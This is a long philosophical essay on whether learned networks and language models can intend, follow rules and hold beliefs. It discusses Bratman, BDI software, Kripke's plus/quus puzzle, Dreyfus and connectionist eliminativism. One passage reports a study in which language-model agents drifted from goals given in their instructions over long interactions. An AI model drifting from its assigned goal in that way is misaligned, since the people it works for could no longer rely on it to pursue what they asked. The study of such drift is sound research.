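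Only model-based choice involves planning in the sense of search. Neither model-based nor model-free choice requires commitment, but engineers can add it to either. For example, they can give a model-free system routines called options, which, once started, keep running until a stopping condition is met.

Suppose a corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, with a café at each end. Reaching either café earns 10 points and ends the game, and each step subtracts 1 point. A program stores the layout and these rules. Before each move, it calculates how many points it would score by going to each café from its current cell. It then moves one cell towards the better café and erases the calculation. From cell c, going to the left café would score 10 − c points, and going to the right café would score 10 − (10 − c) = c points.

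The program starts in cell 5, where each café is worth 5 points, and it goes left at random. In cell 4, the left café is worth 6 points and the right one 4, so it goes left again. In cell 3, the values are 7 and 3. Then a gust of wind blows it to cell 6, where the left café is worth 4 points and the right one 6, and it turns round. The program had kept going left only because each step left made the left café the better choice again. Someone watching might have thought it intended to go to that café, but it never had that intention, so it did not change its mind when it turned round.

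Now suppose an engineer adds a memory slot where the program stores its first choice of café. From then on, it only works out how to get to that café, and it reconsiders only if the café closes or a gust moves it five cells or more. If the wind blows this program from cell 3 to cell 6, it keeps going left and scores 2 points fewer than if it had turned round. But it has less to calculate, and a friend waiting in the left café can rely on it more. If the wind blows it to cell 8 instead, it reconsiders and turns round. Some flexibility of this kind is good in people too. Makowski (2016) argues in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* that the planning theory needs a norm of plasticity as well as one of stability.

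Both programs plan in the sense that they search. The program without the slot may even act for reasons, by Butlin's standard, and one could credit it with something like an intention in action at each step. But it intends nothing about its later moves. The slot does some of what Bratman says intentions do, since it keeps a decision in place and rules out the alternative. It is unclear whether a single entry about a single café is enough for intending, just as it is doubtful whether a single table entry is enough for believing.

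Real software can work without commitment too. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents a formal framework in which an automated car deliberates afresh in every state and need not keep to the course it chose before. *Intentional policy graphs*, a method for explaining software agents' behaviour, ascribes an intention to an agent when it is likely enough to fulfil a desire from its current state. By that criterion, the program without the slot would intend to reach the left café until the gust of wind and the right café afterwards. Such ascriptions may help people predict what a program will do, but they do not require the program to have anything that resists reconsideration.

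### Intentions as data structures

From the late 1980s, computer scientists built the roles Bratman gave intentions into what became known as belief–desire–intention (BDI) software. A BDI program keeps separate records of what it treats as true, what it is supposed to bring about and which plans it has adopted. In the design Bratman published with David Israel and Martha Pollack in 1988, a filter blocks new options that conflict with an adopted plan, so the program spends no time on them. An override lets an option through if it seems important enough. The adopted plans are incomplete, and another component looks for ways to fill them in. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes such plans as partial commitments, which save the agent from deciding everything afresh at every moment.

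Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque worked out when a program should give up a goal. In their 1990 theory, an agent has a persistent goal if it will keep the goal at least until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. An intention is a persistent goal to do something. Their example of the difficulty is Willie, a household robot whose owner asks it for a beer. One version of Willie agrees and then does something else. An improved version brings the beer even after the owner has said "never mind". The next version smashes the last bottle on the way, because its rules let it drop a goal that has become impossible.

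*Intention as Commitment toward Time* names three commitment strategies that Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished in 1991. An agent with blind commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. Single-minded commitment also lets the agent stop when it believes that success is impossible, and open-minded commitment lets it stop when it no longer has the goal. Even with such rules, a standing intention does not determine when to act on it, as Ferreira (2026) points out in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*. The agent also has to recognise that the time has come.

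A programmer writes and labels the intentions in a BDI program, so nobody has to search for them. BDI software therefore shows that a machine can have states with these roles. Whether a learned network could acquire such states without anyone writing them depends partly on whether they would help it during training. They would not help in the corridor, where a network trained to earn points would learn to turn round in cell 6, because going on would lose it 2 points. Training is more likely to favour a network that carries its decisions forward if looking ahead takes a lot of computation, or if others have to rely on what the network will do. A language model might also pick up persistence from human text, whether or not it improved the model's performance.

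### Looking for the roles in language models

Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a panel on whether the concepts behind BDI software apply to language models. Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues more specifically that forming an intention means committing oneself, whereas chatbots use methods that turn a reward model, which scores possible answers, into approximately optimal choices. But developers typically use the reward model during training, and the finished chatbot does not use it when answering. Inferring from the training method that the chatbot never commits itself would be the redescription fallacy. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) claims that language models treat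 every turn of a conversation as a fresh problem, much like the corridor program without the slot. Experiments could check this claim, but the work is conceptual.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied how gpt-oss-20b settles on a move. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and made the model choose immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average and then stayed the same, typically from about halfway through the reasoning. When the model announced a decision in words, its preference had almost always settled earlier, typically about 500 tokens before. The researchers call the point after which the preference no longer changed "commitment", but any process that ends in an answer has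 such a point. Testing whether the model resists reconsideration would require giving it a slightly better option after that point and seeing whether it switches. The model received no record of its earlier moves, so it could only stick to a decision across moves by reaching it again each time.

Other experiments have tested persistence over many choices. In the brain-imaging study *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, people played a fishing game that rewarded them only for filling a net with one kind of seafood. They stuck to their current goal more than an optimal player would. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gave language models a similar game. Most differed from people in how they persisted and switched, but Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the human results on all three measures. Such persistence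 is the kind of stability Bratman describes, but a model could score the same way if it had merely absorbed a human bias from its training text or tended to repeat its last answer.

*Technical Report* (2025) evaluated goal drift by testing how well language-model agents kept to a goal from their initial instructions, in interactions that sometimes exceeded 140,000 tokens. The longer the agents had spent on an instrumental phase of the task, the further their final stated goals departed from the original. When nobody was also pressuring them, agents that drifted nearly always stated a mixture of the original and competing goals. Because the original goal came from the instructions, the results are better evidence of how well a model retains an assigned goal than of whether it sticks to its own decisions.

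*Empty Commitments* (2026) presents a test of whether agents provide the means to do what they say they will do. An agent that promises to send a message on Friday may need to set a reminder, and the test checks whether it makes a tool call that would let it keep the promise. The test does not compare the details of the call with the promise, so a reminder for Sunday could pass. It also covers only a single exchange, so it does not show whether the agent would try another way if the first one failed.

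None of these behaviours is decisive by itself. Suppose the corridor program without the slot lost 3 points whenever it changed direction. After the gust of wind, turning round in cell 6 would bring 6 − 3 = 3 points and going on would bring 4, so the program would go on to the left café without being committed to it. Better evidence would be a single internal state that accounts for several of the roles. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a search in models that write code for a similar state, one that forms before the action begins, leads to the same action in different settings, and lasts while the model carries the action out. The table lists behaviour to look for and what else might produce it.

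| Role of an intention | Behaviour that would show it | What else might produce the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Settling a question | The system picks one of two equally good options and prepares only for that one. | A random first step that makes one option better from then on |
| Resisting reconsideration | It keeps to its choice when another option becomes slightly better, but reconsiders when the difference is large. | A penalty for switching, or a tendency to repeat the last move |
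| Ruling out incompatible options | It turns down an attractive new task because the task would interfere with its plan, and accepts the same task when it has no such plan. | An instruction that covers the particular conflict |
| Calling for means | It looks for the missing steps of its plan and tries another way when one fails. | A fresh search for the best next step at every stage |
| Connecting a decision with later action | It acts on an earlier decision when the occasion arises, without going through the reasons again. | A new instruction to act, or a fresh calculation with the same result |
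| Ending the commitment | It drops the goal once it has achieved it or has good reason to give it up, and also drops steps that served only that goal. | Loss of the original instructions from its input |

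## Whether following a rule requires an inner statement of it

Unlike BDI software, a learned network contains no rules that a programmer wrote. Whether this matters depends on what following a rule requires beyond conforming to it. A planet conforms to Kepler's laws because its orbit fits them, but the laws do not guide it. A child doing sums follows the rule for addition, or tries to, and can get it wrong. If being guided by a rule required an inner statement of it, a learned network could at best conform. Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein gave reasons to reject this requirement.

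### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued against the doctrine that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then acting on it. People can consider rules well or badly. A chess player, for example, may recall a maxim that doesn't apply to the position. If every intelligent act had to be preceded by intelligently considering a rule, the player would need a further rule for choosing which maxim to consider, another for choosing that rule, and so on, so no intelligent act could ever begin.

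Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he knows. The opponent can recite them all and still play stupidly, because he may not notice which maxim fits the position or see how to apply it. Maxims about when to use the others would raise the same difficulty. Ryle saw the same pattern in a Lewis Carroll puzzle. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher gets him to accept another premise, "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true", and he still does not see it. Ryle concluded that "knowing a rule is knowing how", an ability people show in what they do. He agreed that skilled performers observe principles but denied that they have to recite them.

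Language models provide a modern version of the chess player. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, gave several models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but its written steps were also right in only 24 of those 90. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 sums right. These were not the strongest models of 2026, but one example is enough to show that a system can fail to apply a rule that is correctly stated in its input.

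The regress shows that not every intelligent performance can require the performer to consult a rule. Hertzberg (2023) similarly concludes in *Acting Automatically* that acting on an inner representation ultimately requires an ability simply to do things. This does not refute the classical view of the mind. As Jerry Fodor argued in 1968, a computer reads instructions from memory but needs no further instructions to carry out the simplest ones, because its engineers built it to do so. A classical theorist can say that the human mind works the same way. But if some abilities do not require an inner statement of a rule, a network's lack of such a statement does not show that it lacks the ability.

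Ryle thought that to judge whether a performance is intelligent, we have to look at what else the performer can do, because an idiot, a sleepwalker or sometimes even a parrot could produce any single correct performance by accident (passage quoted in De Anza College teaching slides). For reasoning, he mentions avoiding, detecting and correcting fallacies. Besson (2025) argues in *Knowing how to reason logically* that even a rich set of such dispositions does not adequately explain ordinary people's competence with logical rules.

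### Plus and quus

Ryle asked how people manage to apply a rule. Wittgenstein, in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), also asked what makes one application correct and another incorrect. He describes a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he understood the instruction as we would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on". The teacher could explain how to interpret the instruction, but the pupil might take that explanation in an unexpected way too.

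If a rule determined what to do only through an interpretation, then "every course of action can be made to accord with the rule", as Wittgenstein writes in a passage quoted in *Machines of Meaning* (2024). Any course of action could also be made out to conflict with the rule, so it would mean nothing to say that someone had followed it correctly. Wittgenstein thought this paradox came from a misunderstanding, and that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it.

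Saul Kripke developed the paradox into a sceptical argument in 1982. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Neither 68 nor 57 is less than 57, so 68 quus 57 is 5. According to the sceptic, she should therefore answer 5 if she wants to use "plus" as she did before. Her earlier answers don't show which function she meant, because 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. She might say that she learned a general method of counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she meant "quount", which agrees with counting only when both heaps have fewer than 57 marbles. The sceptic is asking which fact about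 her made it true that she meant plus, and does not doubt her memory or that 68 and 57 make 125.

Suppose engineers train a network on all the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56. There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 of these, and the largest result is 56 + 56 = 112. Training reduces the loss, here the squared error, to 0. The training would have been the same if the engineers had taken their labels from a table for quus, because quus and addition give identical results in this range. The engineers then enter 68 and 57, and the network outputs 112.

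An output of 112 has a loss of (112 − 125)² = 169 against plus and (112 − 5)² = 11,449 against quus. The loss is 0 against a capped function that gives x + y for sums up to 112 and gives 112 for any larger sum. The output could therefore be a mistake in addition or the correct result of the capped function. We cannot tell which by calculating the loss, because somebody must first choose the target function.

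Real networks fail in similar ways. Barman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B to add numbers of up to 15 digits. It got 94.44% of such sums right, but only 0.10% of sums with numbers of 16 or 17 digits. Some remedies helped, such as marking the column of each digit in the input. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got no sums right with 21 or 22 digits without these marks, but 72.85% with them. With 23 or 24 digits, it got 34.20% right with the marks.

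Barman and colleagues write that the plus/quus problem predicts such a collapse. But no prediction about performance follows from Kripke's argument. It applies equally to a network that correctly outputs 125, since that network might be computing a function that differs from addition only for numbers nobody has tried. As they acknowledge, the collapse may be partly due to difficulty in representing longer numerals.

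Mathematical constraints can narrow down how a function extends to new inputs. In *Filter Equivariant Functions*, Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025) study functions that turn lists into other lists. Suppose a function treats all items alike, and deleting items before applying it gives the same result as deleting them afterwards. If it turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], it must turn [2, 4, 3] into [3, 4, 2], because deleting any one item must leave the other two in reverse order. One example therefore determines what the function does to every longer list. But this works only if the function obeys the constraints at every length, and Lewis and colleagues admit that a sceptic could question the constraints too.

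### What would make an answer a mistake

One reply to Kripke is that the woman means plus because she is disposed to answer questions about "plus" with the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses three problems for this reply. People have no disposition to add numbers too large for them to grasp. They can also be disposed to make mistakes, like a man who always forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he adds badly, but his dispositions fit some other function perfectly. Finally, meaning plus seems to settle what the woman should answer, whereas her dispositions only determine what she would answer.

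Engineers can discover a network's dispositions more easily than a person's, by running it on new inputs. But this makes the problem of mistakes more obvious. The network's weights dispose it to output 112 for 68 and 57, so on a simple dispositional account it computes the capped function and has made no mistake. Jared Warren tries to solve this problem for people by counting only their stable dispositions under normal conditions, such as when they are not drunk or exhausted. Engineers could similarly discount an output caused by a faulty memory chip, but the network's hardware was working properly when it produced 112.

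*A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) argues more generally that no physical thing can follow a mathematical rule in virtue of its physical properties alone. If that is correct, the conclusion applies to brains as much as to networks, so it gives no reason to treat them differently.

Another answer appeals to the history of a disposition. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) discusses male hoverflies, which chase females by turning at an angle that depends on how fast the female's image moves across the eye. An invented "quoverfly" rule could fit every successful chase so far but prescribe something absurd for an image speed that has never occurred. In a passage quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, Millikan denies that hoverflies have the biological purpose of following this rule, because fitting it is not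 what enabled their ancestors to catch females.

Training is also a kind of selection, since it favours weights that bring the outputs closer to the labels. One could therefore say that the network's function is to add, and that 112 is a malfunction. But the training included no number above 56, so neither the values of plus nor those of quus for larger numbers helped shape the weights. To favour plus, one has to assume that the right explanation of the network's success mentions the simpler or more natural function. David Lewis defended an assumption of this kind, on the grounds that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big and quadding does not. Paul Boghossian doubts that the notion of naturalness extends from properties to mathematical functions. One could also point out that the engineers wanted a network that adds, but this gives it a function only in the way that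 a calculator has one. Having a function is also not enough for following a rule, since a heart can malfunction but follows no rules.

Kripke, answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up looking for a fact about the individual. Other people are entitled to say that someone means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes are not too bizarre. By this standard 112 is wrong because the community's answer is 125, but it would be wrong on a pocket calculator for the same reason.

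Barman and colleagues point out that an ongoing practice of correction holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model in a test is only compared with a benchmark, a fixed record of earlier judgements. Developers can reduce this difference by training a model on corrections from its users. But how the learner understands a correction also matters. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, traces the human ability to follow rules to three practices: becoming sensitive to instances of a class, acting jointly, and teaching and learning from one another. Even a simple animal can acquire the sensitivity through conditioning, but people who teach one another can also recognise that, if their answers differ, at least one of them is wrong.

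A learned network can acquire sensitivity to a rule. To test whether a language-model agent also has something like recognition of its own mistakes, one could tell it that some of its answers to sums are wrong, including some that are right. If it gave up only the wrong answers, and then avoided the same mistakes in new sums, it would be doing more than giving in to whoever corrects it. This would make it a better candidate for following the rule, although Kripke's sceptic could still ask which rule it was following.

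None of the three answers explains how a rule guides anyone. According to Boghossian, following a rule requires accepting it, and this acceptance must cause the behaviour in the right way. But applying a rule to a new case seems to require an inference, and making an inference is itself following a rule, so the regress returns. Alexander Miller, drawing on John McDowell, replies that training in a practice enables people who accept a rule to apply it directly, without an inference. Crispin Wright concludes instead that nothing really guides us in the most basic cases.

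Neither Miller nor Wright requires an inner statement of the rule. But by "training" Miller means introducing someone to a custom, which he describes in terms of meaning and thinks nobody can explain in simpler terms. Inferring that a network has had this kind of training because engineers have adjusted its weights would confuse two senses of the word. If Wright is correct, people do not meet the demand for guidance in basic cases either, so a network's failure to meet it would not set the network apart from them, though this would not show that the network adds.

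### Dreyfus on skill and neural networks

Hubert Dreyfus used similar arguments against rule-based artificial intelligence. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that programmers could not capture everyday understanding in rules. Everyday rules hold only if other things are equal, and people can tell when an exception applies because they understand the situation as a whole. If a programmer adds rules for recognising exceptions, those rules will have exceptions too.

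Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages of learning a skill in their book *Mind over Machine* (1986). A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer shows a speed the instructor has named. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, and a competent driver chooses a goal and works out how to reach it. A proficient driver sees immediately that she is approaching a bend too fast but still has to decide what to do, whereas an expert simply slows down. The brothers thought that experts have stopped applying the novice's rules, rather than learned to apply them faster.

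The Dreyfus brothers report a test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan added numbers he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own. This suggests that he did not need to reason consciously about his moves, but it does not rule out unconscious processes that use representations. Schlosser thinks the modest anti-representationalism that Hubert Dreyfus and others hold is unstable.

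Neural networks fitted the Dreyfuses' account of skill better than rule-based programs did. In *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the Dreyfuses welcomed networks as a sign that a system might behave intelligently without a theory of its domain. A trained network can respond to a new case in the way that worked for similar ones, even if no one has specified what makes the cases similar. In 2002, Hubert Dreyfus used simple networks to illustrate how past experience could shape skilled action without any stored representation of it.

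But the Dreyfuses did not regard such networks as intelligent, for a reason that resembles the problem of plus and quus. A new case is similar to earlier ones in countless respects, so every network generalises in some way. They counted a network as intelligent only if it generalised in ways that people find appropriate. Designers can achieve this by restricting the architecture and choosing the examples, but then the network relies on the designers' sense of what is relevant. To have this sense itself, they argued, a network would have to share much of the brain's structure and have human needs, desires and a human-like body.

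Language models are evidence against part of this argument. They have no human body, but they have learned from enormous amounts of text in which people show what they find relevant, and they respond appropriately to many questions that no designer foresaw. The argument is more plausible as a claim about what it takes to have standards of one's own. A model could match human judgements of relevance without anything being relevant to it, just as the network that outputs 125 could give the same answers we do without trying to add.

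### The intellectualist reply

Since Ryle, most academic philosophers have held that knowing how to do something differs from knowing facts about how to do it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. Intellectualists disagree, including Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who revived the view in 2001. They hold that a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows that a particular way of riding is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of it in a practical way. Someone who has only read about cycling does not think of it in that way.

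Stanley and Williamson find two premises in Ryle's regress, which the blog post *Stanley and Williamson on Ryle* (2009) quotes:

1. If one does something, one employs knowledge of how to do it.
2. If one employs knowledge that something is so, one contemplates the proposition that it is so.

If knowing how were a kind of knowing that, the two premises together would require endless acts of contemplation. But Stanley and Williamson object that premise (1) holds only for intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how to. The regress therefore arises only if contemplating is an intentional action, and premise (2) is false if contemplating is understood that way. In Carl Ginet's example, which they cite, someone opening a door uses her knowledge that turning the knob will open it, but automatically, without formulating the thought. The blog post denies that Ryle held either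 premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* similarly explains that by "knowledge-that" he meant considering instructions in order to guide one's actions. If so, he did not direct his regress argument at knowledge that people use without considering it.

Carlotta Pavese gives a further argument for intellectualism about skill. Skills show themselves in intentional actions, and intentional actions depend on propositional knowledge (knowledge that something is so), so skills depend on it too. The second premise is controversial. Davidson described a man who presses hard on a pad to make ten carbon copies and doubts that he is succeeding. If all ten come out, he has made them intentionally without knowing that he was doing so. An intellectualist can reply that he still knew that pressing hard was a way to make copies. Pavese also compares the practical way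 of thinking about a task to a program, which breaks the task down into operations the system can already carry out. A learned network could have something with this structure even if nobody wrote it, but on Pavese's account it would also need propositional knowledge to have a skill.

Ryle and his intellectualist critics agree that people can act skilfully without consulting a statement of a rule. On either view, a learned network without written rules could still follow a rule rather than merely conform to it. Showing that it does would require evidence that it has the wider abilities Ryle looked for, or that it knows the relevant propositions. Even a long record of correct sums shows only that its outputs have conformed to addition so far.

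## Whether a distributed network can contain beliefs and intentions

On the intellectualist account, a network has a skill only if it knows certain propositions, and most philosophers hold that knowing a proposition requires believing it. In a classical program, one could look for a belief among the stored sentences. A learned network stores no sentences, and it mixes the information that would make up one belief with that for many others. In 1990 three philosophers argued that if human memory works this way, people have no beliefs either.

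### How the same weights store many items

A network holds information in its weights, which are fixed after training, and in its activations, which change with every input. NETtalk's characteristic patterns for consonants and vowels were distributed patterns of activation. Information can also be distributed across the weights, as a very small network shows.

Suppose a network with two input units and one output unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where an output of 1 means "true" and 0 means "false". An engineer codes the statement "dogs have fur" as (1, 1) and "fish have fur" as (1, −1). If both weights are 0.5, the network outputs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for dogs and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for fish. Neither weight alone stores the information about dogs, because both answers depend on both weights. To change the answer for fish to 1 while keeping the answer for dogs at 1, the engineer has to change both weights,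 w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains two advantages of distributed storage: it survives damage relatively well, and it can represent similar things with similar patterns, whereas the word "cat" is no more like "dog" than like "fog". But distributed storage also makes it hard to say which part of a network, if any, is the belief that dogs have fur.

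### The argument that there are no beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a network called Network A on sixteen statements such as "dogs have fur" and "cats have fleas". It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units (units between input and output) and 1 output unit, so everything it learned was in 68 weights and 5 biases (numbers added to a unit's sum). Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

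They then trained Network B on the same sixteen statements plus a seventeenth. In older models of memory, each statement has its own node, so adding a statement adds a node and doesn't change the others. But Networks A and B differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the seventeenth statement.

Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Common-sense psychology is a theory, and beliefs are among the things it posits.
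2. According to this theory, each belief is a separate state with its own content, and it can cause particular inferences and actions.
3. Networks like A contain no such states.
4. If human memory consists of networks like A, nothing in people is similar enough to a belief to be one.
5. So if human memory consists of networks like A, people have no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues call the cluster of claims in premise (2) propositional modularity, and they support it with examples. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some emails and talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. Common sense allows that only her desire to see the assistant caused her to go, even if the emails would have been reason enough on another day. In Network A, every hidden unit helps to produce all the answers, so Ramsey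 and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether one stored statement caused a particular output.

Premise (3) concerns only networks whose information is widely distributed, whose hidden units do not individually stand for anything, and whose builders offer them as rivals to psychological theories. It excludes networks meant only to show how the brain implements a classical program, because the beliefs could still be found in the program.

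Premise (4) is needed because a false theory can be about real things. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but not that there were no planets. By contrast, when scientists discovered that heat is molecular motion, they concluded that caloric, the fluid supposed to carry heat, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues think connectionism would likewise show that beliefs do not exist. Another reason they give is that common sense treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports predictions, but the many networks that store this information have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe. They admit that there is no general test for when the things a theory posits do not exist, and that the verdict is a judgement call.

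They defend only the conditional claim that if human memory consists of networks like A, people do not have beliefs. Someone who is sure that people have beliefs can therefore conclude that human memory does not consist of such networks.

Ramsey and colleagues say that the argument extends to desires and the other attitudes, which would include intentions. A woman can give up her plan to fly to Lisbon and keep her plan to visit the dentist, so common sense seems to treat intentions as separate states too. If the argument is sound and our brains are such networks, nobody has ever intended anything. A learned network would then lack intentions just as we do, which would hardly support the claim that machines intend things.

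### Replies to the argument

The simplest reply is that human memory does not work like Network A. *Connectionism* reports the objection that activity in such a network flows only from input to output, so it cannot explain even short-term memory. People can also learn a single fact by being told it once, while a network like A needs retraining. Ramsey and colleagues answer that such failings would not refute their claim, because it is conditional. The point about learning is less clear-cut for current language models. A model told that the keys are in the refrigerator can use this information immediately, without any change to its weights, although it normally loses it once the text is no longer in its input.

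Other critics reject what the argument assumes about common sense. Egan points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that such arguments presuppose that common-sense psychology is a theory. Daniel Dennett denies that we make any claim about separate states in the head when we ascribe beliefs. On his view, a belief is part of a pattern in what a person does and would do, so distributed storage in Henry's brain would not count against his having beliefs. But a pattern in behaviour does not obviously distinguish between Alice's two reasons for going to her office, since she might behave the same way whichever one moved her.

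Andy Clark replied that Ramsey and colleagues had described networks at too low a level. Researchers can record the activation pattern that each input produces in the hidden units and group the patterns by similarity. Two networks with very different weights may group their inputs in the same way. *Connectionism* mentions supporting evidence from Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who found strongly similar activation patterns in networks that differed in structure but had learned the same task. But two people never learn exactly the same things. Francisco Calvo Garzón objects that their patterns for "grandmother" are bound to differ greatly, because they know different things about their grandmothers. An activation pattern also disappears as soon as the input changes, whereas Henry believes, even when he is asleep, that the keys are in the refrigerator.

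Paul Smolensky argued in 1995 that connectionists can describe what networks with the same belief have in common. The two-weight network illustrates how this could work. It outputs more than 0.9 for "dogs have fur" whenever w₁ + w₂ is greater than 0.9. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) look unrelated, but both meet this condition, as do infinitely many others. No single weight stores the information about dogs, but the engineer can still remove it without affecting the information about fish. Subtracting 0.5 from both weights of the original network lowers the output for dogs from 1 to 0 and leaves the output for fish at 0. In a network with hidden units and many stored items, a change that removes one item will usually disturb others.

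This answers the complaint that such networks have nothing in common, but it is a weaker response to the causal part of premise (2). Saying that the weights lie in the region where the output is above 0.9 only restates that the network is disposed to give that answer, whereas Alice's two desires were supposed to be states, one of which could be active while the other was idle.

Researchers have since found something closer to separate causes in activation patterns. Millière and Buckner describe Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues, and later Neel Nanda and colleagues, used probes to read the state of the board from its activations, where it is represented by patterns across many units. When they altered the pattern to represent one square as occupied by the other player, the network's next move changed as the rules would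 require if the square had really changed. These states represent only the current position, not lasting knowledge, and later work suggests that Othello-GPT computes them with a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb. Still, the experiments show that a representation can have its own effects without having its own unit, which counts against quickly inferring from distributed coding that a network lacks separate, meaningful causes.

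### Making tea without a recipe

Intentions keep behaviour organised over time, which Network A was not designed to do. A person making tea has to take several steps in a suitable order. The traditional explanation is that she has a hierarchy of schemas, or inner recipes. The schema for making tea contains one for steeping the teabag and another for adding sugar. In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut presented a network that made tea and coffee without any units for schemas or goals.

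Botvinick and Plaut trained their recurrent network on correct sequences for making coffee and tea. The activity of its hidden units at one step fed back into the same units at the next. At each step, the network received information about the object it was looking at and the object it was holding, and it produced an action, such as picking something up, pouring, or looking at another object. The action changed a simulated kitchen, which supplied the next input. Both drinks can include sugar, but only coffee takes cream. After adding sugar, the network therefore needed a record of which drink it was making, because its current input might not show this. The hidden units carried that record in a pattern that also encoded the current step.

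Random noise in the hidden units degraded this pattern. A little noise produced slips of the kind absent-minded people make, such as adding cream to tea, often where one part of the task ended and another began. More noise broke up the sequence in ways that resembled the behaviour of some patients with brain damage. Botvinick and Plaut concluded that, at least in routine behaviour, schemas and goals need not be separate parts of the mechanism, even if it is convenient to describe them that way.

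In *Hierarchical Schemas and Goals in the Control of Sequential Behavior* (2006), Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice replied that the recurrent network could not account for how flexible people are, which they argued requires explicit schemas and goals that affect behavior. In their own model, schemas are units that compete for control, and each schema serves a goal. A person making tea may tip the sugar in from the packet if she cannot find a spoon, and she leaves it out if she finds the tea already sweetened. This is easy to explain if she represents what each step is for. It is not obvious why a network that has learned which action usually follows which would treat two different actions as ways of doing the same thing, unless its training included both.

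The tea-making network has an inner state that affects what it will do several steps later and does not merely reflect its current input. One could test this by copying the hidden pattern from the sugar step of a coffee sequence into the same step of a tea sequence and checking whether the network goes on to add cream. But such a state does not by itself show that the network has a plan. A man reciting the alphabet also carries on from wherever he is, and he need not have a plan for the remaining letters. A better test of planning would be to sweeten the tea in advance, in a way the network could detect but had never met in training. If it skipped the sugar, completed the other steps, and made similar adjustments elsewhere, there would be reason to think that its inner state concerned the finished drink as well as the next move.

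The dispute has limited bearing on plans for the distant future, because Botvinick and Plaut were explaining routines. Their network also still uses representations. Its distributed pattern of activity differs between tea and coffee and makes the later steps differ accordingly, so the pattern is a good candidate for a representation of which drink is being made. Botvinick and Plaut removed the arrangement in which each part of the task is represented by its own unit.

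### Attempts to get agency out of connectionism

Some connectionists were more hopeful about learned networks than Ramsey and colleagues. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen suggested in a 1991 textbook that the learning procedure gives a network the goal of reducing errors in its outputs, and that its hidden patterns therefore represent things for the network itself. But by this reasoning, an image classifier such as AlexNet would have a goal too. The training procedure, not the classifier, reduces the errors, and after training the classifier does nothing to make its answers more accurate.

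Bechtel (1996), in *Responsibility and Decision Making in the Era of Neural Networks*, assumes that AI research will produce agents that have motivational states and make decisions in a similar way to people. He compares their designers to parents, who are not to blame for what their adult children do if they raised them as well as they could. This comparison concerns responsibility once networks are agents, so it does not help to decide whether they are. Bechtel thinks that putting networks into robots and letting their structure evolve is important for giving them states that are really about something. He also rejects John Searle's view that only our own mental states are intrinsically about things. He thinks we have this impression because we can use language to describe the contents of our other representations.

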